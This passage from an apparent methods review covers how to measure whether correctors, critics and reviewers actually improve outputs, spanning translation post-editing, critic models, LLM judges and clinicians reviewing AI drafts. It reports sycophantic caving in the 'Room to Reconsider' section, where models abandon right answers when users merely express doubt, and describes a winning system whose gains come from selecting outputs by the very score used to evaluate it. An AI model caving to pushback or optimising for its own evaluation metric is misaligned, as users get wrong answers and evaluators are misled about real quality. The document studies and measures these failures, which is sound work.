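| Phrase 2 | Improve fluency | −0.010 | −0.024 | −0.116 | −0.2 |
| SurreyPAI 2 | Blank out the errors and fill the gaps | −0.011 | −0.007 | −0.011 | −4.9 |

Four of the six submissions made the translations worse on average by the main measure. Phrase 3 did so even though its model was told to correct only errors. The ratio is also misleading here, as in the worked example. Phrase 2 lost more quality than Pacifico but has a better ratio because it edited more.

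Two submissions beat the redo baseline on ΔCOMET, but only one did on BLEURT and none did on chrF. Valid differences in wording may explain some of the gap between measures, but some of the published figures also look wrong. The winner's chrF change is exactly zero in five of the six languages, although the system replaced about half of the drafts. Its gain and its ratio together imply about 1.25 edits per word, which is hard to believe of a system that left about half of the drafts unchanged.

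### A corrector tuned to its own score

The winning system, described in *Can QE-informed (Re)Translation lead to Error Correction?* (Padmanabhan, 2025), translated each source from scratch with up to six open models, depending on the language, rather than editing the draft. A version of COMET called COMETKiwi then scored these translations and the original draft, and the system kept whichever scored highest. It kept the draft 2,829 times and chose the translation by one model, TowerPlus-9B, 2,836 times.

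The organisers calculated ΔCOMET with the same version of COMETKiwi that the system used to compare drafts with their replacements. The system replaced a draft only when the replacement scored higher, so ΔCOMET could not be negative for any segment.

A system that keeps whichever of the draft and the retranslation scores higher would show a gain even if retranslating improved nothing. Suppose the two are equally good, and the scoring model independently gives each 0.78 or 0.82 with equal probability. The draft averages 0.80. The higher of the two scores is 0.82 three times out of four, so the selected version averages 0.81. The resulting ΔCOMET of +0.01 is due entirely to chance.

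One of Padmanabhan's examples suggests this happens in practice. When translating a review of game controllers into Chinese, the system replaced a draft that scored 0.7751 with a version that scored 0.7797. The draft uses the normal Chinese gaming terms for the buttons, but the replacement translates "face buttons" as buttons of a human face and "bumpers" as shock absorbers.

Some of the gain may be real, because BLEURT, which the system did not use for selection, also rose. But nearly all of that rise came from Icelandic, which gained 0.053, while the other five languages gained an average of 0.002. Lavie and colleagues also compared the systems on 160 batches of segments, and the winner came first in 157 of them. The result was consistent, but they used ΔCOMET for this comparison too, so it can't show whether readers would agree. Padmanabhan had no human evaluation and acknowledges that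 this leaves the question open.

New test items would not remove this bias, because the system would choose by the same score again. The evaluation needs a different measure, preferably human judgement.

### Better drafts leave less to gain

Results varied greatly by language. Of the eight systems, counting the baselines, seven improved the Icelandic drafts and seven made the Japanese drafts worse. Icelandic had many more weak drafts. Lavie and colleagues conclude that post-editing helps most where the drafts are poor, which is consistent with the break-even formula for right-or-wrong answers.

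They see the same pattern over time. Neural post-editing systems improved the output of older statistical translation software, then struggled when neural translation replaced it. In 2024, language models could improve neural translations. In 2025, most of the drafts came from language models, and language models had trouble improving them.

Comparing languages is weak evidence by itself, because COMET may also be less reliable in some languages than in others. In *Confident but Wrong*, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) kept the language fixed and varied only the drafts. They trained a small model to post-edit two systems' Tamil translations of the same English news. On the better drafts, the model never did better than leaving the text alone, however tightly the researchers restrained it. With moderate restraint, it improved the poorer drafts.

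If many drafts need no correction, it is useful to find those first. In 2026 the WMT conference introduced a task in which systems decide only whether a translation is free of errors. A segment counts as error-free if human annotators scored it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors in it (WMT, 2026). One entry, *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), uses GPT-4.1 mini to look for errors in three passes and labels a segment error-free if none remain at the end.

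Ordinary accuracy would be a poor score for this task. Suppose 10 of 100 segments are error-free. A detector that calls every segment faulty is right 90 times. So is a detector that picks out 12 segments, 6 of them correctly. WMT therefore uses the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of segments correctly labeled error-free, FP the number incorrectly labeled error-free, TN the number correctly labeled faulty, and FN the number incorrectly labeled faulty. The second detector scores (6·84 − 6·4)/√(12·10·90·88), or 0.49. The first scores 0 by convention.

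### Copying too much and editing the wrong things

A post-editing system that fails to improve its drafts may be leaving errors in place or changing words that were fine. Wijesiri and colleagues measured these two failures separately in translations from English into Sinhala. They trained Gemma 3 1B on professional translators' corrections, then compared its output, token by token, with the draft and the translator's version. The table gives percentages of tokens.

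| | Literature, good drafts | News, very good drafts | Web text, poor drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly left alone | 64.5 | 87.0 | 29.4 |
| Missed edit | 29.0 | 7.6 | 36.9 |
| Unneeded edit | 5.2 | 3.7 | 28.4 |
| Correct edit | 1.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |

On literature, the model made only 4 percent of the translators' edits (1.2/30.2), and only 19 percent of the edits it made were correct (1.2/6.4). Encouraging it to edit more would have raised the first figure, but would probably also have led to many more unneeded changes.

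The label "missed edit" can overstate a model's failure, though, because translators sometimes replace acceptable phrases with ones they prefer. When GPT-5.2 classified a sample of the translators' changes to the literary texts, it called 49.5 percent of them purely stylistic.

The researchers then tested whether the model edited too freely. At each step, they multiplied the probability of any token that did not appear nearby in the draft by e^(−λ), where λ is a penalty they can vary. With λ at 0 the model edits freely. With λ at 2, a new token keeps only about 14 percent of its original weight, and with a very large λ the model copies the draft. These are the resulting edit rates, measured this time against the translator's version, so lower is better:

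| | Literature, good drafts | Web text, poor drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Free editing | 25.8 | 56.9 |
| Best penalty | 25.0 | 55.2 |
| Draft left alone | 25.0 | 59.2 |

A moderate penalty helped on the poor drafts because the model had learned some useful edits but was also making too many others. On literature, it had no useful edits to keep, so a penalty couldn't make it do better than copying the draft.

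In poor drafts, only 16 percent of the model's edits count as correct, yet together the edits brought the text closer to the translator's. The token labels depend on an approximate alignment of the texts, so some of the "unneeded" edits may have been harmless or mislabelled.

Draft quality doesn't explain everything either, because the same model improved English–Marathi drafts that were about as good as the Sinhala literary ones. Wijesiri and colleagues suspect that the Sinhala translators corrected similar phrases in conflicting ways, which left the model no rule to learn. They removed the stylistic corrections and trained again, but this didn't fix the problem.

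The model's confidence also did not help identify which edits to trust. Its correct edits had an average probability of 0.81, and its unneeded edits had an average of 0.80. Tokens it wrongly copied averaged 0.95, the same as tokens it correctly copied.

*LangMark* (2025) examines the same two failures for whole segments. The dataset contains 206,983 segments of English marketing text, each with a machine translation into one of seven languages and a linguist's correction. Many of the faults depend on context, as when a German draft translated a sales "pitch" as tar. The researchers gave eight language models 20 similar examples for each segment and calculated precision and recall, counting a segment as a hit when both the model and the linguist changed the draft.

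Models with high precision and low recall did best overall. GPT-4o was one of these, and its edits raised the average chrF score across the seven languages from 81.1 to 81.9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught more of the segments that needed work but also changed many that didn't, and the average fell to 78.4. Five of the eight models produced text that scored below the unedited drafts. All of them made fewer edits than the linguists, so a model can make too few edits overall and still change many segments that were fine.

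The chrF scores somewhat favour models that change little, because the linguists made the references by editing the drafts. Segment-level precision and recall also don't measure the quality of an edit, so a model gets full credit for spotting a faulty segment even if its edit makes the segment worse.

All these language models date from 2024. Developers now also train translation models to post-edit. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes one that learns from a stronger model's corrections so that it can repair drafts while in use.

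### What professional writers changed

Evaluators often have to judge a prose revision by which version reads better, because there is no source text to check it against. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired 18 professionally trained writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The resulting collection, LAMP, contains 8,035 edits, each with the writer's reason for making it.

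The most common reasons for editing were awkward wording (28 percent), poor sentence structure (20 percent), unnecessary explanation (18 percent) and clichés (17 percent), in similar proportions for all three models. Writers mostly replaced text (74 percent of edits), sometimes cut it (18 percent) and rarely added any (8 percent). Excluding cuts, about 30 percent of edits changed the meaning. For example, one writer replaced "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words that floated between them" with "time to think of what to say", then added a new fact about the character's boyfriend, which no reference text could have anticipated.

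The writers also disagreed about what needed changing. Three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, and one averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph while the other two averaged about 6. If one writer's choice of passages is the standard, another writer's precision is 57 percent, or 23 percent if the reason for the edit must match too. Language models reached 46 percent on the first measure, only 11 points below a human writer.

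The researchers then asked 12 of the writers to rank three versions of each paragraph, without telling them where the versions came from. Nobody ranked a paragraph they had edited. For the model's version, a language model either found the weak passages itself or received the passages that a writer had marked, and then rewrote them. These are the average ranks, where 1 is best:

| | Model finds the passages | Writer marks the passages |
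|---|---|---|
| Edited by a writer | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| Edited by a model | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Unedited | 2.55 | 2.47 |

Experts preferred the writers' edits to the models' edits, and the models' edits to no editing. Showing the models where to edit made no difference, which suggests that they were worse at rewriting than at locating faults. The experts had the same training as the writers and had learned the same list of faults, so other readers might rank the versions differently. The result is from 2024, and newer models may edit much better.

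A follow-up, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), tested whether models could replace the expert judges. Models were given pairs of versions from LAMP and asked which was better. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 37.8 percent of pairs and the reasoning model o3 on 41.4 percent, both below the 50 percent expected from guessing. A small model trained on the writers' edits and scores agreed on 72.6 percent.

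The researchers used this trained judge much as Padmanabhan used COMETKiwi, but then checked the result with people. A model produced 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts, and the researchers discarded those that scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random remaining edit and the highest-scoring edit. The drafts had an average rank of 2.26, the random edits 2.09 and the highest-scoring edits 1.58, where 1 is best. The random edits were only slightly better than the drafts, so most of the improvement came from selecting the edit with the highest score. The judge was also more reliable when its scores were further apart. An individual expert agreed with it 55 percent of the time when two versions scored within half a point of each other on its ten-point scale, and 80 percent of the time when they differed by more than three points.

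Participants in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) edited AI drafts to match their personal style. Those who valued efficiency tended to want to work that way again, while those who put originality first were somewhat more likely to prefer writing alone. The same revision could therefore help one writer and not another, so a study of prose should record each writer's goal.

### Adjusting for a judge's mistakes

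A judge that is usually right can still be useful if one knows how often it errs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a model that marks each output as acceptable or not. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good outputs it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of faulty outputs it rejects. People measure both on a sample that they have labelled themselves. If a share θ of the outputs is really good, then on average

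share accepted = q₁·θ + (1 − q₀)·(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, which comes from medical screening:

adjusted share = (share accepted + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of good texts and rejects 70 percent of faulty ones. If 50 percent of the drafts are good, it accepts 60 percent of all drafts. If a corrector raises the share of good texts to 60 percent, the judge accepts 66 percent, so the real gain of 10 points looks like 6. The adjustment recovers the true share of good texts after correction, since (0.66 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 is 0.60.

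This works only if the judge's error rates are the same for drafts and corrections. Suppose a corrector makes the prose smoother without removing any faults, and the smoother prose lowers the judge's specificity from 70 to 60 percent. The judge now accepts 65 percent of the texts instead of 60, although none has improved. The labelled sample should therefore include both drafts and corrections, with separate error rates for each.

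The sample also needs to be fairly large. For a judge with these error rates that accepts 30 percent of outputs, Lee and colleagues calculate that a 95 percent interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 labelled examples, however many outputs the judge scores. If q₀ + q₁ is close to 1, the judge is hardly better than guessing and the formula divides by a number close to zero.

### Fixes and breaks that never happened

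Judging errors do more damage when one counts fixes and breaks. Suppose an editor rewords 1,000 texts without changing the quality of any of them, and 600 are good and 400 faulty throughout. The same judge, with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 70 percent, marks each text before and after, and its errors the second time are independent of those the first time. On average, the results are:

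| Verdict before → after | Good texts | Faulty texts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted → accepted | 486 | 36 | 522 |
| Rejected → accepted (apparent fix) | 54 | 84 | 138 |
| Accepted → rejected (apparent break) | 54 | 84 | 138 |
| Rejected → rejected | 6 | 196 | 202 |

The editor appears to have fixed 138 of 340 faulty texts, a fix rate of 41 percent, and broken 138 of 660 good ones, a break rate of 21 percent. Both true rates are zero. The errors cancel in the net change, which is correctly zero, but anyone who looked only at the break rate would think the editor often damaged good texts.

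The false changes can also hide a real improvement. If the editor had fixed 30 texts and broken none, a perfect judge would give a McNemar z of 30/√30, or 5.5. With this judge, the counts would be about 151 fixes and 133 breaks, giving a z of about 1.1, which could easily be chance.

Applying the Rogan–Gladen adjustment to each verdict removes the false changes on average. An acceptance counts as (1 + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1), here 1.17, and a rejection as (q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1), here −0.5. These values look odd for a single text, but they average 1 over good texts and 0 over faulty ones. If s is the value before the edit and t the value after it, then

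estimated fixes = sum of (1 − s)·t over all texts

For breaks, the formula is the sum of s·(1 − t). In the example, the four rows of the table contribute −101.5, 241.5, 11.5 and −151.5 to the estimated fixes. These contributions add up to zero, as they should.

The formula assumes independent errors. In practice, a judge may make the same mistake about two similar versions, which produces fewer false changes than the table shows. One can measure false changes directly by including some pairs that differ only trivially, for example by a harmless synonym. Any fixes and breaks among those pairs come from the judge. If the corrector left a text unchanged, the first verdict should stand for both versions.

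## Critic models: finding, locating and repairing faults

A critic model can find a real fault without improving the output, because the model that revises the output may ignore the criticism, misinterpret it or make the repair incorrectly. If the critic reports a fault that doesn't exist, the reviser may introduce an error into something that was right. Measuring a critic's effect therefore requires tracing its criticisms through to the final output.

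### From the fault to the final output

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. A critic checks them all, and a reviser decides what to do about each criticism:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 900 |
| Critic reports a fault | 80 | 45 |
| Critic puts the fault in the right place | 60 | – |
| Reviser acts on the criticism | 45 | 36 |
| Result | 36 fixed | 27 broken |

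Accuracy rises only from 90 to 90.9 percent, even though the critic flags 80 percent of the wrong answers and only 5 percent of the right ones. The corrections fix 36 wrong answers and break 27 right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (z = 1.13).

The fix rate is so much lower than 80 percent because the losses multiply:

fix rate = noticed × located × acted on × repaired = 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.36

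break rate = falsely flagged × acted on × spoiled = 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.03

Each number is a share of the cases that reached that stage. (The example assumes that the reviser never fixes an answer when the critic points to the wrong place. A real reviser sometimes would, by solving the problem again.)

The separate shares show which improvement would help most. A critic that detected every wrong answer would add 9 fixes. Halving its false alarms would prevent 13 or 14 breaks, because there are nine right answers for every wrong one. A reviser that acted on every well-located criticism would add 12 fixes, but it would probably also act on more of the false alarms.

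*Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) measures detection, uptake and repair separately in groups of models that solve mathematics problems together. In one arrangement, the reviewer's criticisms were more precise, but the next answer changed far less often after a valid criticism, and the group repaired fewer errors. Scoring only the reviewer would have overrated that arrangement. The study doesn't establish whether the solver failed to take in the criticism or gave more weight to its own reasoning.

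A fair comparison of critics gives them all the same drafts. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one model solves each problem once, and every reviewer accepts or rejects that solution without seeing the right answer. The first model then revises the rejected solutions once. The reviewer's ability affected which solutions went back for revision, but not how well the first model repaired them. Unreadable reviews count as acceptances, so the study reports how often they occur. Without that figure, a reviewer with formatting problems could be mistaken for one that is cautious about rejecting.

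### Scoring a critic by the faults it names

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. The researchers paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug, so that they knew what CriticGPT should find. Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing their sources. They rated whether each critique named the planted bug, missed a serious problem, contained a nitpick or invented a problem. They agreed much more about whether a critique named the planted bug than about the other questions.

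CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers, who typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On bugs that ChatGPT made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's in 63 percent of comparisons. But CriticGPT invented more faults than people did. When reviewers started from its comments and could delete or add to them, they wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, and their critiques contained fewer invented faults than the model's.

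Longer critiques named more real bugs but also more invented ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing one by its predicted quality plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. They didn't know which balance would be best for training other models.

OpenAI researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had called flawless. Among the answers where CriticGPT reported a problem, people who read its critiques found a substantial fault in 24 percent. Second reviewers working without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 percent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and persuasive critiques may have lowered some ratings.

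Some newer benchmarks include faultless inputs, so they can directly measure how often models invent faults. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models detect a false premise in a request for recommendations. On 400 matched pairs of requests, 11 models detected 49 percent of the flawed premises and wrongly objected to 0.55 percent of the sound requests. But in *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests models that accept images, models with higher recall can also raise more false alarms.

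How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what they cost. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the code reviewer that OpenAI put into everyday use after CriticGPT. They accepted lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy reviewer. Their rule for the value of a comment is

value = p·S − V − (1 − p)·A

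Here p is the chance that the comment is correct, S is what a correct comment saves, V is the effort of checking it, and A is the harm from a false alarm. Rearranging shows that a comment is worth making when p is above (V + A)/(S + A). Suppose checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A warning about a bug that would waste two hours is worth making if it has at least a 12 percent chance of being right. For a slip that would waste only 6 minutes, the chance must be at least 94 percent.

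At OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. That figure doesn't show whether the changes improved the code or whether the comments they ignored were wrong.

### Scoring a critic by the outputs that result

McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critiques led to better decisions. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed its tests, without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help significantly, so success at naming planted bugs didn't carry over to this harder task. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find pairs that people couldn't easily tell apart, and the critic rarely found the remaining bugs in a single critique.

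*RealCritic* (2025) scores critiques by the corrected answers they lead to, and gives evidence that the accuracy of a critic's verdict is a poor substitute for this measure. People rated critiques from CriticBench, an earlier benchmark that gives credit for correctly judging whether a solution is right. They rated 68 percent of the critiques with correct verdicts as high quality, compared with 78 percent of those with incorrect verdicts.

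In *RealCritic*'s main test, a model receives a question and another model's solution, then writes a critique and a corrected solution. The benchmark has 2,093 questions in eight sets, and about half of the solutions are right, so the do-nothing baseline is 50 percent. Each model also answered the questions alone, which gives a redo baseline. These are average percentages of right answers for four of the six models:

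| | Do-nothing baseline | Redo baseline | After critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 50.0 | 59.3 | 65.6 |
| Mistral-Large | 50.0 | 58.9 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4o | 50.0 | 58.6 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 50.0 | 67.6 | 58.7 |

All four models improved on the solutions they received, but GPT-4o and the Qwen model would have done better by solving the problems from scratch. The redo baseline for o1-mini may be too low. Working alone, it scored 68 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions, while the other models all scored at least 87 percent. Wrongly formatted answers could explain the low score, and would make o1-mini's critiques look more useful than they were.

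The averages also hide large differences between subjects. After GPT-4o's critiques, 84.6 percent of answers to school word problems were right, but only 30.5 percent of answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy on GPQA would have been almost 20 percentage points higher if the solutions had been left alone.

*RealCritic*'s scores also depend on the reviser, which is the same model as the critic. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) holds the reviser fixed and compares critiques from larger and smaller models. A judge that never saw the revisions rated the larger models' critiques higher, but in some cases the reviser followed them less faithfully.

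*FeedEval* (2026) reports something similar for essays. Two models revised essays using feedback that GPT-5.1 had rated as high or low in quality. The highly rated feedback didn't consistently produce larger improvements, but feedback chosen by the paper's own evaluator did. The revisers had only 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, so they may have been unable to use some good advice. Even so, the result is a reason to test a critic together with the small reviser it will work with.

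### Finding a fault and repairing it

In 2023, Tyen and colleagues collected 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, with the first mistake marked in each flawed solution. GPT-4, the best model at finding mistakes, identified the right step, or correctly reported no mistake, in 52.9 percent of cases. Human annotators agreed with one another almost perfectly, so the mistakes weren't obscure.

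For the repair test, PaLM 2 wrote a different version of the step marked as faulty and continued from there. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step. Averaged over the five tasks, PaLM 2 fixed 28 percent of wrong answers when it restarted at the mistake, twice the 14 percent it fixed when it restarted at a random step.

Restarting at a real mistake could also turn a right answer wrong if the answer had been right despite the mistake. On the shuffled objects task, PaLM 2 corrected 43.9 percent of wrong answers but made 6.7 percent of right ones wrong. Tyen and colleagues calculate that these rates would raise a starting accuracy of 50 percent to 68.6 percent but lower a starting accuracy of 99 percent to 92.8 percent. The 6.7 percent figure comes from only 45 right answers, 3 of which became wrong, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

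These models are now old, but later work finds the same difficulty. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble locating the first error in a student's solution even when given a correct one. In *RPCBench*, the main obstacle was noticing a false premise, since models that noticed one could usually locate it and respond sensibly.

Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, followed corrections further, through whole games. They studied a Qwen3.8 model playing ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games whose rules the player must discover. In six of eight costly failures, the model had already found a useful rule and then misread evidence in its own output. The researchers returned to five decision points and sampled replies under three conditions. They compared each next step with the one taken in a successful game:

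| Added to the conversation | Next steps that matched, average of the five points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% |
| Advice to check | 23% |
| The fact the model had missed | 68% |

The model could use the fact but didn't find it when told to check. Even the improved next steps didn't clearly lead to better games. The researchers tested a package that combined such notes with other aids, including a way to restart a level. The average score was 19.19 over 975 games with the package and 18.84 over 975 games without it. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −1.0 to +1.7, so the package may have slightly raised or lowered scores. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the notes from that of the other aids.

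Another experiment tested one kind of note by itself. The model often made several moves at once and saw only the final board, so it could miss a colour that appeared and vanished in between. The model completed a level of one game in 13 of 30 attempts without a note about the missed colour and 24 of 30 with it. The researchers designed the note after seeing the model fail at that level, so this is weak evidence that it would help elsewhere. In three other games, the model mentioned the colour in 29 of 30 attempts with the note and 9 of 30 without it, but it completed 14 of 30 with or without the note.

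Starting from four points in failed games, the model completed the level in 19 of 40 attempts without help, so a useless correction tried once would seem to work about half the time.

Aioanei and colleagues also trained the model to check its rules against the record of the game. After training, it checked 82 percent of the rules it wrote, up from 18 percent, but completed only 55 levels, down from 141. Its typical reply became more than three times as long under the same time limit, so the checks may have been sound but too slow.

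### Flagging a forecast without repairing it

Some critics only detect faults. *The Forecast Critic* (Bhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed language models a graph of past values and a forecast, and asked whether the forecast was reasonable. On 500 artificial examples, half of them deliberately distorted, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.97 for a human expert. In a separate test with promotions, the models had most trouble with forecasts that left out a rise in sales even though past promotions had produced one, a fault that a retailer would particularly want to catch.

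The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 forecasts of real product sales. At first the models called the vast majority unreasonable, so the researchers told them to flag only obvious errors. The share flagged still ranged from 2 percent for Llama 4 Maverick to nearly 40 percent for Claude 4.0 Opus. Depending on the model, the median error was 17 to 74 percent higher among flagged forecasts than among the rest.

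The flags were therefore informative, but a large error isn't always correctable. Some products sell so erratically that any forecast will be far off. Leaving a random sample of the flagged forecasts unrevised would show whether planners can improve such forecasts.

### Limiting the reviser to the diagnosed faults

Wang and Wu (2026), in *Diagnose, Then Repair*, try to prevent overcorrection in translations of English shopping text. A critic model, Claude Opus 4.5, lists each error with its location, type, severity and a suggested fix. A second model may edit only what is on the list. The critic also receives similar passages from the company's past translations.

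The table compares the drafts with two kinds of correction. In one, Opus diagnoses and edits in a single step. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes the edits from Opus's list. The scores are from COMET-22, which compares a translation with a reference.

| | Draft | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 86.4 | 89.4 | 89.9 |
| Chinese | 87.8 | 88.7 | 90.8 |
| Spanish | 83.0 | 89.6 | 90.9 |
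| French | 87.2 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| Italian | 87.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Japanese | 89.1 | 93.5 | 92.9 |

Both methods improved on the drafts, but separating the steps helped in only three of the six languages. Most of the gain came from the past translations. In German, the two-step method raised the score by 0.1 points with a basic list of errors, by 0.2 with detailed criteria and the restriction on edits, and by 3.5 when the critic also saw the past translations. Without a redo baseline, we can't tell whether a fresh translation made with the same examples would have gained as much.

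The references came from the same store of translations as the examples, so some of the gain may come from matching the company's usual wording. That is useful to the company but isn't evidence of better translation in general. COMETKiwi, which uses no reference, scored the two-step versions below the drafts in Italian and Japanese.

Wang and Wu also had seven models make a second round of edits to the German text. Five lowered the COMET-22 score, one left it unchanged and one raised it by 0.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked 32 percent of the segments it had just corrected as still containing errors, compared with 5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A rule that continues editing until the model finds no more errors would therefore stop at very different points with different models.

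### Feedback that expresses only doubt

Users often challenge an answer without naming a fault. The model may then correct a mistake, or it may abandon a right answer, which researchers call caving. Studies of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily, mostly count cases of caving.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted both. Small open models answered multiple-choice questions and, after every answer, right or wrong, were told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They could then write up to either 96 or 1,024 tokens before giving a final answer. In the table, caving counts as a break. Each cell shows the result for the 96-token limit first and the 1,024-token limit second.

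| | Fix rate (%) | Break rate (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 12.3 → 43.2 | 8.4 → 13.6 | −1.3 → +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 21.8 → 43.1 | 13.0 → 12.6 | −2.6 → +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 21.3 → 49.6 | 3.6 → 3.6 | −0.1 → +3.9 |

When allowed longer replies, the models corrected many more mistakes, while how often they gave up correct answers under pushback changed much less. Evaluators who cut replies short would miss most of the benefit of pushback and might conclude that it does harm.

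But the benefit may come from the chance to reason rather than from the pushback. Each model gave its first answer as a single letter, with no reasoning, and could first work through the question in its long reply. Separating the two effects would require a baseline in which the model answers again with the same room to reason but no pushback.

Even with long replies, pushback doesn't always help. OLMo-2-7B corrected 36.8 percent of its wrong answers to the science questions and changed 12.8 percent of its right ones to wrong ones. At those rates, pushback raises accuracy only if the model starts below 74.2 percent. It started at 76.6 percent and fell by 1.2 points, though with 500 questions that could be chance.

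What a model says about the challenge poorly predicts whether it will abandon its answer. On the general knowledge questions, OLMo opened 80 percent of its long replies by conceding to the user but abandoned only 19.7 percent of its right answers. Confidence is also an imperfect predictor. Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3 percent of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90 percent.

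Lee also altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity to try to stop it from giving in when challenged, in a test where it answered without reasoning. The break rate fell from 6.1 percent to zero, but the fix rate fell from 13.8 to 1.5 percent, and accuracy didn't change. The model had become less likely to change any answer, right or wrong. These results come from models of at most 8 billion parameters and one wording of the challenge, so the balance between fixes and breaks may differ for larger models or when users give reasons.

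## Human reviewers of AI drafts and recommendations

A doctor who reviews an AI-drafted reply to a patient can send it unchanged, edit it, or write a new one, while a judge who sees an algorithm's recommendation can only follow or overrule it. To score either reviewer, an evaluator has to know whether each output was good or faulty and what the reviewer did with it.

### Counting good and faulty drafts separately

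Suppose software drafts 1,000 replies for a clinic. A panel of doctors, who don't know what the reviewer did, later judges 800 of the drafts good and 200 faulty:

| | Sent unchanged | Edited | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good drafts | 700 | 80 | 20 | 800 |
| Faulty drafts | 60 | 100 | 40 | 200 |

The catch rate is the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer edited or discarded, here 70 percent (140/200). The overrule rate is the share of good drafts that the reviewer edited or discarded, here 12.5 percent (100/800).

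These rates differ from the fix and break rates because an edit can miss the fault. A doctor might improve the greeting and leave a wrong dose in the reply. If that happened in 30 of the 100 edited faulty drafts, and the other edits and all the replacements were sound, the fix rate would be 55 percent (110/200). The break rate is probably far below 12.5 percent, since rewording a good reply usually leaves it good. For yes-or-no recommendations, the two pairs of rates are the same, because overruling a wrong recommendation always produces the right one.

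### What acceptance and edit rates leave open

The reviewer in the table accepted 76 percent of the drafts and sent 60 faulty ones unchanged. A colleague who accepted the same share at random would send 152 faulty drafts unchanged, and would have a catch rate and an overrule rate of 24 percent each.

The general relationship is

share changed = faulty share × catch rate + good share × overrule rate

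If reviewers change 24 percent of drafts and 20 percent of all drafts are faulty, their catch rate could be zero (if they overrule 30 percent of the sound drafts) or 100 percent (if they overrule 5 percent of them). In practice, the faulty share is usually unknown too.

Trends in how often a reviewer changes drafts are just as ambiguous. If better software reduced the share of faulty drafts from 20 to 5 percent, the first reviewer would change about 15 percent of drafts instead of 24 without becoming any less careful. A reviewer who had stopped reading closely could produce the same drop. Disagreements also don't always mean that the AI was wrong. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* cites a study of hospital quality data in which nearly half of the disagreements between AI and human reviewers were the humans' errors. Counting every disagreement as an AI mistake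 would have about doubled the AI's error count.

Much of the research on AI-drafted messages to patients nevertheless relies on these measures. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts, and edit distance and message length were common measures. In real clinics, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always edited them first. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4 percent of the drafts. But the software also wrote drafts for the 80 percent of messages that received no response, so an unused draft wasn't necessarily a bad one.

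Edit distance has a similar weakness for clinical notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* points out that text-similarity scores usually give one figure for a whole note and don't show what changed. Adding "no" before "allergies" may prevent serious harm, but it counts as a much smaller edit than changing 50 words to shorten a long paragraph, which may correct nothing.

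Clinicians surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported checking about 70 percent of AI-drafted content on average. The survey can't show whether they skipped the passages least likely to be wrong or trusted the software too much.

Scoring the text before and after review avoids the problem. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Omissions may be the hardest errors to catch, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

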